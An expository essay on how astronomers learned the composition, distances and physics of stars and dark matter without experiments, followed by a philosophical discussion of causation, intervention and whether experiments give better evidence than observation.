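Although astronomers can rarely experiment, they have found out what stars consist of, how far away many of them are and why they shine. This success, which is the best argument that a science can do without experiments, depends partly on experiments that chemists and physicists did on Earth, just as Newton's case for gravitation depended on experiments with colliding balls and pendulums.

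### Comte and the composition of stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued in his *Cours de philosophie positive* that experiment was obviously impossible in astronomy. Sight was the only sense that could reach the stars, he argued, so astronomers could only measure angles and count time. From these they could work out shapes, distances, sizes and motions. But he wrote of the stars that "we shall never be able by any means to study their chemical composition", as quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction*. He thought their true average temperatures could never be known either.

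The measurements that would refute him already existed. In 1814 the Bavarian optician Joseph Fraunhofer had spread sunlight into a band of colours with a prism and mapped more than 500 dark lines in it. He also saw different lines in the light of some stars. For over 40 years, nobody knew what most of the lines meant.

In *Chemical Analysis by Observation of Spectra* (1860), the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff and the chemist Robert Bunsen describe melting salts of sodium, lithium and other metals onto a platinum wire, holding it in a flame and viewing the light through a prism. Each metal produced bright lines at its own positions. The lines stayed in place when they replaced the chlorides with bromides, iodides, oxides, sulphates and carbonates, and when they used flames of very different temperatures, from alcohol to hydrogen. The positions of the lines therefore identified the metal, whichever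 of these compounds or flames they used.

Another experiment connected the bright lines to Fraunhofer's dark ones. Lithium in a flame gives a bright red line, but when full sunlight shone through the flame, the line turned black. A hot gas absorbs the same colours it emits, so when a brighter light shines through it, dark lines appear at those colours. Kirchhoff and Bunsen concluded that the dark lines in sunlight come from gases in the Sun's atmosphere, and that chemists could identify these gases by finding substances with bright lines in the same places.

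Kirchhoff soon matched about 60 bright lines of iron with dark lines in the solar spectrum. He estimated the probability of each match arising by chance at no more than one half, so the probability of all 60 doing so was at most (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. Comte was right that astronomers could only look at the stars, but he underestimated what they could learn by looking, because he could not know which features of starlight carried chemical information until someone had burned the chemicals.

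Identifying an element does not show how much of it there is. The Sun's iron and calcium lines are so prominent that astronomers long assumed its composition resembled the Earth's. In 1925 Cecilia Payne used the new theory of how heat strips electrons from atoms to calculate how the strength of a line depends on temperature. She found that hydrogen was about a million times as abundant as a typical metal. The astronomer Henry Norris Russell thought this impossible, and she wrote that the figure was "almost certainly not real". Four years later he used other methods and also concluded that hydrogen was far more abundant than the metals. The theory Payne used also let astronomers infer the temperature of a star's outer layers from its lines.

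### Helium, nebulium and coronium

Astronomers also found bright lines that matched nothing known on Earth. In three famous cases they proposed a new element:

| Proposed element | Wavelength of the line | First seen | Actual source | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 587.6 nm | 1868, near the Sun's edge | A new element | 1895 |
| Nebulium | 500.7 nm | 1864, in a nebula | Oxygen without two of its electrons | 1927 |
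| Coronium | 530.3 nm | 1869, in the Sun's outer atmosphere | Iron without 13 of its electrons | About 1940 |

The helium line is yellow and close to a pair of sodium lines, but it does not coincide with either. The astronomer Norman Lockyer attributed it to an unknown element, and many chemists were sceptical. In 1895 William Ramsay treated a uranium mineral with acid and saw the same yellow line in the spectrum of the gas that came off. Physicists then noticed that the line from Ramsay's gas was two lines very close together. Astronomers re-examined the Sun with better instruments and found that the solar line was double too.

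By the 1920s, physicists knew that the periodic table had no room for another light element, so nebulium had to be something familiar in an unfamiliar state. Ira Bowen worked out what it was from the energy levels of oxygen, which he knew from laboratory measurements of ultraviolet light. When an atom drops from one level to a lower one, it emits light whose wavelength in nanometres is about 1,240 divided by the energy difference in electronvolts. Oxygen that has lost two electrons has levels at 2.514 and 0.038 electronvolts:

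1,240 / (2.514 − 0.038) ≈ 500.8

Chemists had never seen this line because an undisturbed atom takes about half a minute on average to make the drop. In an ordinary laboratory gas, another particle hits the atom and takes the energy long before that. A nebula is far emptier than any vacuum Bowen's contemporaries could make, so its atoms have time to emit the light.

Walter Grotrian and Bengt Edlén explained the coronium lines in a similar way, using Edlén's measurements of atoms that electric sparks had stripped of many electrons. One of the lines comes from iron that has lost 13 electrons, which happens only above a million degrees. Hardly anyone had expected the Sun's outer atmosphere to be so hot, because the visible surface is about 5,500°C, and physicists still disagree about what heats the atmosphere.

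All three measurements were sound, and astronomers inferred a new element from each, but only helium was real. Kirchhoff and Bunsen had reasoned the same way in 1860, when they concluded from two blue lines in a flame that there was a fourth alkali metal. They were right, and they could check by extracting the metal, now called caesium, from mineral water. Lockyer couldn't do the same because he had no sample of the Sun. He had the correct explanation 27 years before Ramsay, but the case for nebulium looked just as good at the time, and more precise measurements of the same lines would not have shown which element was real.

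### Measuring distances

Comte was right about distances. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of the star 61 Cygni, its slight shift against more distant stars as the Earth goes round the Sun. If *p* is half the total shift in arcseconds, the distance in parsecs is

*d* = 1/*p*

Bessel found *p* to be about 0.31 arcseconds, which gives 3.2 parsecs, or a little over 10 light-years, compared with the modern figure of 11.4. The method is pure geometry, but it gives distances as multiples of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. In 1961 astronomers measured that distance much more accurately than before by sending radio pulses to Venus and timing the echoes, so even this step now includes something close to an experiment.

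For more distant stars the shift is too small to measure, and astronomers need an object whose true luminosity they know. In 1912 Henrietta Leavitt published a study of 25 Cepheids, stars that brighten and fade regularly, in the Small Magellanic Cloud. The brighter ones had longer periods. Since all of them are at nearly the same distance from Earth, the ones that looked brighter were more luminous. Leavitt's choice of stars eliminated distance as a confounder without any intervention. By the inverse-square rule for brightness, a Cepheid that looks 10,000 times fainter than another with the same period should be 100 times as far away.

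In the 1920s, the astronomer Edwin Hubble used Cepheids to show that the Andromeda nebula is a separate galaxy, which he estimated to be 900,000 light-years away. By 1929 he had compared the distances of galaxies with the speeds at which they recede, which astronomers calculate by measuring how far known spectral lines have shifted from their laboratory wavelengths. His figures implied that the universe had been expanding for just under 2 billion years. But by the late 1940s, laboratory measurements of uranium and lead in rocks had put the Earth's age at more than 3 billion years.

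Walter Baade found the main error. When the lights of Los Angeles were dimmed during the Second World War, he used the dark skies over nearby Mount Wilson to photograph individual stars in the centre of Andromeda. He concluded that galaxies contain two populations of stars, which differ in age and composition. Each has its own kind of Cepheid, and at a given period the younger kind is about four times as luminous. Astronomers had set the luminosity scale with variable stars of the older population and then applied it to Cepheids of the younger one in other galaxies. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so a star four times as luminous as expected must be twice as far away. In 1952 Baade announced that distances to other galaxies were about double the accepted values, which also doubled the estimated age of the universe. He had further evidence for the new distances from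 the new telescope on Palomar Mountain, which did not show a certain type of faint variable star that should have been visible if Andromeda were only 900,000 light-years away.

No laboratory could have found the two populations of stars. The ages of the rocks indicated that something was wrong, but not what. Baade corrected the distance scale by making a different kind of observation.

### The missing solar neutrinos

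The Sun shines by turning hydrogen into helium. Each new helium nucleus releases about 26.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy and two neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Sunlight brings 8.5 × 10¹¹ MeV per second to each square centimetre at the Earth's distance, so the number of neutrinos crossing that area every second should be about

2 × (8.5 × 10¹¹) / 26.7 ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰

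To predict how many solar neutrinos have enough energy for a given detector to register, astrophysicists need a model of the Sun's core and the rates of several nuclear reactions. Physicists measure those rates with accelerators.

In the late 1960s Raymond Davis installed a tank with 615 tonnes of dry-cleaning fluid in the Homestake gold mine in South Dakota. Very rarely, a neutrino turns a chlorine atom in the fluid into radioactive argon. Models of the Sun predicted about 1.4 argon atoms a day, but over some 25 years Davis found an average of about 0.5. To check that he was not losing the rest, he added a measured amount of ordinary argon before each run and recovered about 95% of it.

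The deficit could mean that the Sun was producing fewer neutrinos than the models predicted or that something happened to them on the way. Most of the neutrinos that Davis could detect come from the decay of boron-8, and their number varies roughly as the 25th power of the core's temperature. A core 4.3% cooler than the models assumed would reduce that number by two-thirds, since 0.957²⁵ ≈ 0.33. The other possibility was that neutrinos exist in several types and change from one to another, in which case the detector would miss some of them because chlorine reacts only with the electron type. For decades many physicists suspected that the model of the Sun was wrong. By the 1990s, studies of vibrations on the Sun's surface had confirmed the model's account of the interior so closely that a core cool enough to explain the deficit was hard to believe, though this did not show that neutrinos change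 type.

The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO) in Canada was built to test which of the two explanations was right. It contained 1,000 tonnes of heavy water, whose hydrogen nuclei each have a neutron as well as a proton. Only an electron neutrino can turn that neutron into a proton, but a neutrino of any type can knock the two particles apart. In 2002 SNO reported 1.76 million electron neutrinos from boron-8 per square centimetre per second and 5.09 million of all types, compared with the 5.05 million that the solar model had predicted. The Sun was producing about as many neutrinos as predicted, but about two-thirds of them were arriving as other types.

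SNO's comparison did not depend on knowing how many neutrinos the Sun produces, but it left open how they change. The Sun's magnetic field might have affected them, for example. The KamLAND detector in Japan tested this with antineutrinos from nuclear reactors about 180 kilometres away on average. Physicists used the reactors' power to calculate how many antineutrinos to expect. By the end of 2002 KamLAND had detected 54 instead of the expected 87 or so, and the Sun's magnetic field could not have caused this shortfall because the antineutrinos came from reactors on Earth.

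In the simplest version of the theory, the probability that an electron antineutrino with an energy of *E* MeV is still of the electron type after *L* metres is

1 − sin²(2*θ*) × sin²(1.27 Δ*m*² *L* / *E*)

Here *θ* measures how strongly the types mix and Δ*m*² is the difference between the squares of two neutrino masses. If all the masses were zero, Δ*m*² would be zero and no neutrino would change type. With the values that fit the data, an antineutrino of 3.6 MeV has only about a 15% chance of still being of the electron type after 180 kilometres, while one of 5.5 MeV is almost certain to still be of that type. KamLAND later found a pattern of this kind, blurred because the reactors were at different distances. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and the number of antineutrinos fell accordingly. This natural experiment confirmed that the antineutrinos came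 from the reactors.

### What physicists learned from the sky

The solar neutrinos are also good evidence that observing nature can reveal new physics before laboratory experiments do. The standard theory of particle physics had assumed that neutrinos have no mass, and no laboratory had shown otherwise when Davis found fewer solar neutrinos than predicted. Japanese physicists obtained the first strong evidence that neutrinos change type in 1998, from neutrinos that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. Experiments with electron antineutrinos from reactors then confirmed the change of type that natural sources had already suggested.

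In 1676 Ole Rømer noticed that eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io came later than expected when the Earth was farther from Jupiter, and inferred that light takes time to travel. Hippolyte Fizeau was the first to measure the speed of light on Earth, in 1849. In 1953 the astronomer Fred Hoyle argued that stars could not make enough carbon unless the carbon nucleus had an excited state with an energy of about 7.7 MeV. Nuclear physicists at the California Institute of Technology doubted it, but they looked for the state and found it at about that energy.

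In these cases astronomers could observe conditions or distances that no laboratory could match, and they reached correct conclusions first. But Hoyle started from laboratory data on nuclei, and Davis's deficit was informative only because accelerator experiments had helped physicists predict the correct number of neutrinos.

### Evidence for dark matter

Comte wrote that dark bodies might outnumber the visible stars, but that astronomers could at most suspect their existence. Astronomers now have strong evidence for dark matter, although they have never manipulated any of it. The philosopher Ian Hacking considered this lack of manipulation a reason to doubt such objects.

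One line of evidence comes from rotating galaxies. If gravity keeps a star in a circular orbit of radius *r* at speed *v*, the mass inside the orbit is roughly

*M* = *v*²*r* / *G*

In the 1970s Vera Rubin, Kent Ford and others found that orbital speed stays nearly constant far from the centres of spiral galaxies. If it is 220 kilometres per second at both 25,000 and 75,000 light-years from the centre, the larger orbit must enclose three times as much mass. The visible stars and gas between the two orbits have far too little mass to account for the difference. With only the visible matter, the speed at the outer orbit would fall to about 220/√3, or 127 kilometres per second.

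Gravitational lensing provides a check that does not depend on orbits. Mass bends passing light, and Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) notes that large galaxies bend it more than their ordinary matter can explain. In the Bullet Cluster, two galaxy clusters have collided. Their gas, which makes up most of their ordinary matter, slowed down, but lensing shows that most of the mass kept moving with the galaxies.

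The microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, shows traces of sound waves. In those waves, light exerted pressure on ordinary matter but not on dark matter, so their pattern reveals the proportions of each. *Hunting dark matter* (Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues, 2026) gives dark matter's share of the universe's mass and energy as 27%, compared with about 5% for ordinary matter. It adds that the background and the abundances of the lightest elements are strong evidence against dark matter being made only of ordinary particles. The argument from element abundances again uses reaction rates measured at accelerators.

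All this evidence is gravitational, so it could be explained by unseen matter or by a different law of gravity, a choice like the one astronomers faced over Vulcan. Kahlhoefer and colleagues regard particles as the leading hypothesis but accept that modified gravity could be an alternative. Modified gravity predicts the rotation of many galaxies well but does much worse with galaxy clusters and the cosmic microwave background.

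Gravity also cannot reveal what the particles are. The motions of stars imply that a cubic centimetre near the Sun contains, on average, about a third to two-thirds of a proton's mass in dark matter. At the lower figure, the stars would move in the same way whether each litre held about three particles, each as heavy as 100 protons, or about 30, each as heavy as 10.

### The search in 2026

To learn more, physicists wait for a dark matter particle to hit something. The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment (LZ) uses 10 tonnes of liquid xenon and sits in the mine where Davis counted argon atoms. Its physicists cannot control the dark matter, so in Herschel's terms they are observing it. But they control the target and the shielding, and they expose the detector to known radioactive sources to learn how it responds.

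No experiment has conclusively detected dark matter. Searches usually report an upper limit on the particle's cross-section, the effective area that a proton or neutron presents to it. Kahlhoefer and colleagues give the LZ experiment's limit as 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres for a particle about 40 times as heavy as a proton, roughly seven times stricter than the best limits from the rival experiments PandaX-4T and XENONnT. For more than two decades, the Italian experiment DAMA/LIBRA has recorded a signal that rises and falls with the seasons. Dark matter could cause this, because the Earth's speed through the galaxy changes as it orbits the Sun. But many other things vary with the seasons, and under most common assumptions about dark matter, this explanation conflicts with the results of other experiments.

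These detectors are now sensitive enough to register solar neutrinos. *Probing the Solar ⁸B Neutrino Fog with XENONnT* (2026) reports a flux of about 5 million boron-8 neutrinos per square centimetre per second, with an uncertainty of 2 to 3 million. This agrees with SNO's measurement. Solar neutrinos, which Davis struggled to detect, are now a background that can hide a dark matter signal.

In September 2026 LZ announced a single unexplained event in 220 days of data. A xenon nucleus appeared to have recoiled with an energy of 248 thousand electronvolts, in a part of the data where the collaboration expected only 0.0106 background events. *Exothermic dark matter and the 248 keV nuclear recoil in LUX-ZEPLIN* (2026) gives the significance as 3.4 standard deviations, or 2.6 after correcting for all the other places where something odd could have appeared. With only known backgrounds, a search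 like this would produce a result at least this striking about 0.5% of the time. The probability that a background caused this event is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible the alternative is. The simplest kinds of dark matter should mostly cause recoils of much lower energy, and LZ had already searched the same data for those and found none.

The collaboration does not claim a discovery. One member, quoted in Penn State's *Experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter*, had "never seen an outlier hold up this well under scrutiny". Even if the event is real, physicists can learn little about the particle from it, because, as *Endothermic dark matter with a light dark photon* (2026) shows, models with clearly different recoil spectra fit the event's energy almost equally well.

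Bandyopadhyay, Ramasamy and TP (2026), in *The Electron-Recoil Response Tail and the LZ High-Energy Event Background*, question LZ's background estimate. Ordinary radiation usually strikes an electron in the xenon rather than a nucleus. These electron recoils leave more free electrons than nuclear recoils that produce the same amount of light. LZ's event left 269, while an electron recoil of the same energy would typically leave about 1,240. In LZ's published simulation, only about one such recoil in eight million falls far enough short to look like the event. But Bandyopadhyay and colleagues constructed distributions with the same mean, variance and skewness, and nearly the same 10%, 50% and 90% points, whose probabilities for this rare shortfall differ by a factor of more than 100,000. A departure of less than half a per cent at those points could make electron recoils as common in that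 part of the data as all the backgrounds in LZ's estimate. They argue only that the published calibration does not exclude this behaviour, not that xenon behaves this way. Measuring the rare shortfalls directly, with known sources, would show whether it does.

Astronomers can also test some kinds of dark matter by using the Sun as the target. Dark matter particles that collide with nuclei in the Sun should accumulate there, and if they annihilate one another, some of the energy should escape as neutrinos. *Search for dark matter annihilation in the Sun* (2026) found no excess of neutrinos from the Sun in 15 years of data from the ANTARES neutrino telescope. Its limits on collisions that depend on the nucleus's spin are stricter than those from the underground detectors for particles more than about 100 times as heavy as a proton. However, the ANTARES limits depend on the assumption that the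 particles annihilate, and the underground limits do not.

LZ is due to collect 1,000 days of data by about 2028, according to *Construction and Science of SURF* (2026). If dark matter causes one such event every 220 days, the full data set should contain four or five.

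## Whether knowledge requires intervention: the philosophical positions

Nobody can manipulate dark matter, and philosophers disagree about how important that is. Some hold that an advanced science has no use for causes, so it loses little if it cannot intervene. Ian Hacking argued that the best reason to believe in an unseen thing is that we can use it as a tool, and that astrophysicists should not claim to know what distant objects are really like. Others defend astronomy against him, or deny that experiments are generally better than observations.

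### Whether science needs causes at all

David Hume pointed out that when one billiard ball hits another, people see the first ball arrive and the second move off, but they never see anything that forces the second to move. However long they watch, they learn only that events of one kind regularly follow events of another. Hume concluded that the idea of a necessary connection comes from habit. After enough repetitions, people expect the second ball to move, and they mistake this expectation for something in the balls.

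In the 1911 edition of *The Grammar of Science*, the statistician Karl Pearson, who gave correlation its standard formula, called cause and effect "still another fetish" of modern science and proposed to replace it with degrees of correlation. But he had trouble doing without causes in his own work. In 1899 he and his colleagues found that the length and breadth of skulls correlated in a mixed collection of men's and women's skulls, although they hardly correlated within either sex. He called such correlations spurious. This one described the collection correctly, since anyone who knew a skull's length could guess its breadth a little better, and it was spurious only as evidence that length and breadth have something to do with each other.

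Bertrand Russell called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" in *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem* (1913). He first attacked the principle "same cause, same effect". Someone who puts a penny in a ticket machine expects a ticket, but an earthquake may wreck the machine before the ticket comes out. To guarantee the ticket, the cause would have to include the machine's surroundings, but the more of them it includes, the less likely it is ever to recur.

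Astronomers, Russell argued, do not use the principle anyway. They have "merely a formula" for bodies that attract each other, and it works equally well in both directions of time. For short time steps Δ*t*, one can rearrange the approximate rule for a planet's next position as

next position + previous position = 2 × (current position) + acceleration × Δ*t*²

Swapping "next" and "previous" leaves the equation unchanged, so astronomers can calculate past eclipses the same way as future ones. In this sense the future determines the past as much as the reverse, but nobody thinks that next year's eclipse causes last year's.

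Russell added that people can discover such a formula only in a nearly isolated system. The solar system is one, because the Sun pulls on the Earth about 38 billion times as hard as does the nearest star system, Alpha Centauri. Experimenters usually have to create this isolation themselves.

In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright answered Russell with a letter from TIAA, a company that insures college teachers. TIAA told her that its customers live longer on average than those of commercial insurers, but that it would not be true to say "if you own a TIAA life insurance policy you'll live longer". Giving up smoking is an effective way to lengthen one's life, while buying a policy is not. This difference is a fact about the world, but correlations alone do not reveal it, because owning a policy and not smoking are both associated with long life.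 Cartwright concluded that there must be causal laws as well as laws of association.

One might hope to find the effective strategies by holding other factors fixed, without mentioning causes. Cartwright's reply uses a real case. In 1973 the graduate school at Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap largely disappeared when statisticians compared applicants to the same department, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most people. With invented figures for two departments, it disappears completely:

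| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 480 of 800 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Department B | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Both departments | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |

But the gap might also disappear if someone grouped the applicants by how well they roller-skated, and nobody would accept that as a defence of the university. The department is relevant because applying to a crowded one makes rejection more likely, while roller-skating has no such effect. So choosing the right grouping requires prior causal knowledge. The choice also depends on which effect is in question. Comparing applicants within departments can show whether each department treated men and women alike, but not whether, for example, advisers had steered women towards the crowded ones.

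A defender of Russell can reply that these examples involve very incomplete descriptions. Someone who knew the complete laws of physics and the state of every particle could calculate what would happen with and without the insurance policy, without grouping people. Nobody has such a description of a person, so doctors and insurers need causes, while astronomers calculating orbits do not. According to PhilPapers' *Causal Eliminativism*, Russell later became more accepting of causal terms in science, and neo-Russellians now hold that causation exists but not at the level of fundamental physics. They can accept what Cartwright says about insurance and still deny that causal laws are basic laws of nature.

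### Believing in what one can use

In his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking describes an experiment in which physicists looked for quarks by measuring the electric charge on a small ball of niobium. When he asked how they altered the charge, a friend told him they sprayed the ball with positrons or electrons. He concluded, "If you can spray them then they are real." Theories of the electron have changed greatly, but someone who uses electrons to alter something else relies on only a few of their causal properties. *Extragalactic Reality Revisited* (Allzén, 2023) quotes Hacking's precise version, in which "manipulating an entity, in order to experiment on something else" commits someone to the entity's existence, while experimenting on the entity itself is not enough.

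Philosophers still disagree about what Hacking's argument is. *What is Hacking's argument for entity realism?* (2016) lists five readings, and on one of them it is not an argument at all. Being usable as a tool cannot be the only reason to believe that something existed, since we believe in dinosaurs but cannot use them to study anything else, and Hacking did not say that it was. In *Extragalactic Reality* (1989), he acknowledges that his earlier argument does not apply to distant galaxies and leaves open whether there are other grounds for realism about them. He then argues separately against realism in astrophysics. In his view, astrophysicists may accept models that fit their observations but should not claim that the models are true of things nobody can observe. Boyd and Matthiessen quote him as saying that astronomy "is not a natural science at all".

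Anderl (2015), in *Astronomy and Astrophysics in the Philosophy of Science*, finds three arguments in Hacking's paper, one of which concerns gravitational lensing. If space were full of small masses too faint to detect, they would bend and magnify the light of whatever lay behind them, and astronomers could not tell a bright object from a magnified one. In the 1960s two astronomers suggested that quasars, which look like stars but are extremely luminous, were just active galaxies that a lens had brightened.

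Astronomers have since learned to recognise such lenses. When a small mass drifts in front of a star, it multiplies the star's brightness by

(*u*² + 2) / (*u*√(*u*² + 4))

Here *u* is the apparent distance between the lens and the star, as a multiple of an angle that depends on the lens's mass and the distances involved. The star looks 1.34 times as bright when *u* is 1 and about ten times as bright when *u* is 0.1. As the lens passes, the star brightens and fades symmetrically and by the same factor in every colour, whereas most variable stars change colour. Astronomers reported the first events of this kind in 1993. They had already found two quasars side by side with nearly identical spectra in 1979, and suspected that these were two images of one quasar, produced by a larger lens. By the 1990s they had better evidence for this. Changes in brightness, which would be unrelated in two separate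 quasars, appear in one image about 417 days after the other because the light takes a longer path.

Hacking's second argument was that astrophysicists often have several incompatible models that fit the same observations, so they cannot claim to be approaching the truth. Anderl replies that most modern sciences rely on models, and that astrophysicists keep refining theirs and testing them against new observations. But Anderl accepts that being unable to test the parts of a model separately is a problem. Modellers can then make a wrong model fit each new observation by adding complications, so the fit is poor evidence that they understand the object.

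Finally, Hacking argued that astronomers still work as they did in antiquity, by observing the sky and adjusting their models to match. Dudley Shapere answered in 1993 that astronomers also use some objects to investigate others, as when they detect dark matter with a gravitational lens. This meets a weaker condition that Hacking himself had suggested, namely that scientists can use a thing's well-understood causal properties to affect something else. But the comparison with the electron spray is imperfect, because the physicists could switch off the spray and check that the charge stopped changing, while astronomers can't switch off a lens.

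Not all philosophers who share Hacking's focus on things rather than theories require manipulation. Cartwright allows belief in the most likely cause of what people observe, and Anjan Chakravartty lets the strength of belief depend on the degree of causal contact. Allzén argues that even these versions do not support belief in black holes, and notes that one can also read this as a reason to reject these versions. The evidence from the centre of the Milky Way favours the second reading. A star called S2 goes round a dark object there every 16 years, at an average distance of about 1,030 times that between the Earth and the Sun. By Kepler's third law, the object's mass in Suns is

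1,030³ / 16² ≈ 4.3 million

S2 comes within about 120 Earth–Sun distances of the object, so all this mass must fit into a region about four times as wide as Neptune's orbit. A theory of knowledge seems too strict if it gives no reason to believe that something massive and compact is there.

### Interventions that nobody performs

People also make causal claims about things they cannot manipulate. In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. Nobody can move continental plates, so they justified the claim that friction between plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake by comparing the plates with seismologists' artificial models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* objects that a small model may leave out processes that matter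 at full size. Judging that a model resembles the plates in the right ways therefore requires already knowing something about what causes earthquakes.

A free choice does not guarantee a good test either. If a doctor freely decides to give patients a useless drug, the choice may still affect their recovery, through their expectations rather than through the drug. James Woodward's definition of an intervention excludes choices that affect the outcome by such a separate route, and it does not mention agents. On his account, "*X* causes *Y*" means that *Y* would change under some intervention on *X*, whether or not anyone carries it out.

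An obvious objection is that this account is circular, because it explains causes by interventions and interventions by causes. Woodward accepts that it does not explain causation in non-causal terms. But to test whether *X* causes *Y*, an experimenter needs to know only about other causal links, such as whether the coin toss that assigns the treatment could affect the patient in some other way. If the experimenter already had to know whether *X* causes *Y*, nobody could learn anything new about causes from an experiment.

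The Moon causes tides, but there may be no physically possible way to intervene on the Moon without also affecting the tides directly, because any body massive enough to change its orbit would itself pull on the oceans. Woodward answers that we can still use a well-founded theory to work out what would happen if the Moon moved. Newton's law implies that the Moon's tidal pull varies as the inverse cube of its distance, so halving the distance would make the pull eight times as strong. This allows causal knowledge of distant objects, but only for people who already have a theory that covers the case.

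Interventions on galaxies are harder to define. In some of the causal graphs that astronomers have inferred, an arrow runs from a galaxy's velocity dispersion to the mass of its central black hole. But for stars held together by gravity, the dispersion *σ*, the mass *M* and the size *R* are linked, roughly by

*σ*² ∝ *GM* / *R*

One could double the dispersion by quadrupling the mass or by shrinking the galaxy to a quarter of its size. These changes might affect the black hole differently, and no change could double the dispersion while leaving both mass and size alone. We therefore cannot tell from the arrow what would happen until we specify how the dispersion changes. Doctors face a similar ambiguity with total cholesterol, which a drug could lower by reducing either the "good" kind or the "bad" kind. An intervention on the black hole's mass is much clearer, because halving it would hardly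 alter the gravity in most of the galaxy.

The idea of intervention fails when the system is the entire universe, because an intervention comes from outside the system and nothing is outside the universe. Judea Pearl has concluded that causes disappear from a model that includes everything. They are also absent from Russell's formula for gravitating bodies, which covers the whole system and leaves nobody outside who could change anything.

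### Whether experiments provide better evidence

In 2019 Adrian Currie and Arnon Levy defended the view that experiments are a privileged way to confirm hypotheses. According to Boyd and Matthiessen, who disagree with them, Currie and Levy argue that an experimenter can at best isolate an object from its surroundings, change only the properties of interest, and repeat the procedure as often as necessary. This control produces plenty of detailed and relevant data. Currie and Levy accept that an object in a laboratory may be less typical of nature, but think that researchers who give up control to study a more typical one usually get weaker evidence.

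Samir Okasha had offered a more formal argument in 2011. Suppose the hypothesis is that everything with property *F* also has property *G*. An experimenter gives an object property *F* and then checks for *G*, so finding *G* must make the hypothesis more probable. An observer who simply comes across an object with both properties has no such guarantee. An example from the statistician I. J. Good shows why:

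| | All ravens are black | One raven is white |
|---|---|---|
| Black ravens | 100 | 1,000 |
| White ravens | 0 | 1 |
| Other birds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that a random bird is a black raven | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a random raven is black | 100% | 99.9% |

If these are the only two possibilities, someone who picks a bird at random and gets a black raven has evidence of about ten to one against the hypothesis that all ravens are black. Someone who instead looks for a raven, finds one and sees that it is black has slight evidence for the hypothesis.

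But the second person did nothing to the raven. Okasha recognised this and called such organised observation a rudimentary experiment. Mikhalevich, in *Intervention and Experiment*, replies that knowing the object has *F* before checking for *G* is what matters, however one came to know it. The astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse knew in advance that the light of certain stars would pass close to the Sun, and then measured whether it bent. Boyd and Matthiessen add that every science they know of collects data in this organised way. If organised observation is enough to get the benefits of an experiment, astronomers already get them without intervening.

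Mikhalevich's main example of finding a cause without intervening is the physician John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. Two companies supplied water to many of the same streets. One drew it from a part of the Thames that London's sewage polluted, and the other had moved its intake upstream in 1852. Over seven weeks, cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 houses supplied with the polluted water and 37 per 10,000 supplied with the cleaner water. Mikhalevich argues that Snow would have got the same result if he had assigned the water to houses at random, which would have been unethical.

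Snow could not say how water transmits the disease, so one could object that he found only a correlation. Mikhalevich answers that random assignment would not have revealed the bacterium either. With random assignment, however, Snow would not have had to show that the two companies' customers were alike. He could show this because he knew that both companies supplied rich and poor, often in neighbouring houses.

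Mikhalevich argues that experiments mostly offer convenience. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth watched baboons in Botswana for years and became convinced that the animals keep track of one another's rank. They then played recordings in which a high-ranking baboon seemed to submit to a lower-ranking one, to see whether the listeners were surprised. They could have waited for this to happen, but when an event is rare enough, waiting means doing without the evidence, so convenience can determine what people can find out.

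Currie and Levy make a similar point about natural experiments, which they say seldom repeat. Boyd and Matthiessen reply that this depends on the subject. Mass extinctions are very rare, but cosmic rays arrive all the time, and at energies no accelerator can reach.

Boyd and Matthiessen also cite a formal result that favours observation. When researchers set a variable themselves, they lose information about its usual causes. For example, if they tossed a coin to decide which nurseries kept a lamp on, they might learn whether lamps cause myopia, but they could not learn whether near-sighted parents tend to leave more lights on.

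In their view, researchers should ask how clear a method's signal is, how well they understand the background, and how precisely they can distinguish and vary the conditions that produce the effect. They mention two ways to measure how long a free neutron lasts before it decays. Physicists can count the decays in a beam of neutrons, or trap very cold neutrons in a container and count the survivors. For years the two methods gave lifetimes that differed by about nine seconds in roughly 880. Both methods are experiments, so the disagreement had to come from something other than whether researchers intervened, such as neutrons that escaped or decays that the detectors missed.

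Some defenders of experiment say that it is better in principle, since astronomers would learn more about how ring-shaped galaxies form if they could smash galaxies together. Boyd and Matthiessen respond that a method researchers cannot use is irrelevant when they are choosing a method. That is a fair answer for a researcher planning a study, but it does not show that astronomers know as much about galaxies as they would if they could experiment on them.

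### Traces of past events

The philosopher Carol Cleland argued in 2002 that scientists who study the past have an advantage of their own, because an event usually leaves many traces and a few of them may be enough to identify it. The asteroid that struck the Earth 66 million years ago left a crater in Mexico and a thin layer of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, at sites around the world. All these traces would be very hard to produce without an impact. Cleland says researchers look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one hypothesis explains much better than its rivals do.

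Anderl gives an example from astronomy. Suppose the spectral lines of a gas cloud are unusually broad and some of its molecules have unusually high energies. Several clouds moving at different speeds along the same line of sight would explain the broad lines but not the energies. A shock wave from an exploding star would explain both, and astronomers can then look for other lines that a shock should produce.

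Even so, Anderl doubts that inferring the past is easier than experimenting. Many stories may fit the few traces that survive, just as many unknown factors may influence an experiment. Anderl imagines forbidding anyone to touch a laboratory experiment. The possible explanations of the result would stay the same. That seems right, but the experimenter could no longer test them one by one.

*Excavation in the Sky* (Yao 2023) reports another criticism of Cleland: scientists first need a reason to regard something as a trace. The reason is often a regularity they can check in a laboratory. For example, an archaeologist who finds that a piece of wood has a quarter of its original radioactive carbon left infers that the tree died about 11,500 years ago, because physicists have measured that half of this carbon decays every 5,730 years.

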